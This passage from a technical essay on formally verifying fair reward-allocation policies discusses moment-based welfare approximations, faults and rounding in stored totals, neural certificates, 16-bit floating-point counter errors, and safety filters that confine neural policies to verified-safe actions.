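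A verifier can also approximate the distribution of accumulated reward. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) fits a mixture of standard probability distributions to its mean, variance and higher moments. This gives more information than the mean alone, but matching a few moments does not guarantee the right welfare score. Suppose B always receives 1. If A receives 1 or 3 with equal probability, A's reward has mean 2 and variance 1. It has the same mean and variance if A receives 0 with probability 0.2 and 2.5 otherwise. But expected Nash welfare is 1.37 in the first case and 1.26 in the second.

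### Errors in the stored totals

A proof that a policy is fair usually assumes that the policy's record of past rewards is correct, but it can easily account for predictable rounding. As with RAVI, rounding totals down never overstates a policy's score if welfare rises with every party's total and the verifier predicts the policy's actions from the same record the policy uses. An upper bound on the optimum requires rounding up. In both cases, Nash welfare needs a finer rounding grid than egalitarian welfare when a party's total is close to zero.

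Faults in the record can do more damage. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that errors in a system's state or memory can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Suppose a policy always serves whichever of two districts, A and B, has the lower recorded total, and each has received 300 deliveries. If a fault resets B's counter to zero, the next 300 deliveries all go to B, which leaves the true totals at 300 for A and 600 for B even though every decision follows the verified rule. If the fault had reset both counters, the policy would have continued alternating between the districts.

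To cover such faults, the verifier has to track both the true totals and the recorded ones. If each of two records can be wrong by at most 1 in either direction, each pair of true totals has nine possible pairs of records, and the earlier 10.2 million combinations become about 92 million. If the records can take any value from 0 to 100, there are about $10^{11}$ combinations. Regularly comparing the counters with delivery receipts would keep errors small and make the proof much easier.

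### Neural policies that take totals as input

When there are finitely many states and totals, the verifier can run a neural policy on every input and store the results in a table. In the two-party example, this takes about 350 million evaluations over the 100 steps, which is practical for a small network. With five parties, it would take more than $10^{14}$ evaluations.

If the totals can take any value in a range, the verifier cannot test them all. Ammann's plan for such systems relies on neural certificates. A network learns a function whose properties guarantee the desired behaviour, and a small trusted program then checks those properties. The upper bound $U$ is a natural choice for this function, with each party's total among its inputs. Finding such a function can be difficult, but Ammann expects checking it to be far easier. The check must cover every possible input, because a function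 that satisfies the inequalities on a million training examples may still violate them elsewhere.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that treat a computer's numbers as real numbers may not apply to the actual program. A policy's stored totals are enough to cause the second problem. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. Suppose a policy serves the party with the lower counter and breaks ties in favour of A. The parties would take turns forever if the counters were real numbers, but 16-bit counters both eventually reach 2,048 and stay there, so A receives everything from then on.

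A designer can guarantee some limits without verifying the network. The verifier first finds a safe set of state and memory combinations, each with at least one action that is certain to keep the run inside the set. A simple filter then lets the network choose only among those actions. The limit holds however badly the network chooses, as long as the model includes everything that can happen and the filter's own record is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which a backup system maintains a smaller set of core safety rules when the car leaves the conditions covered by the main specification.
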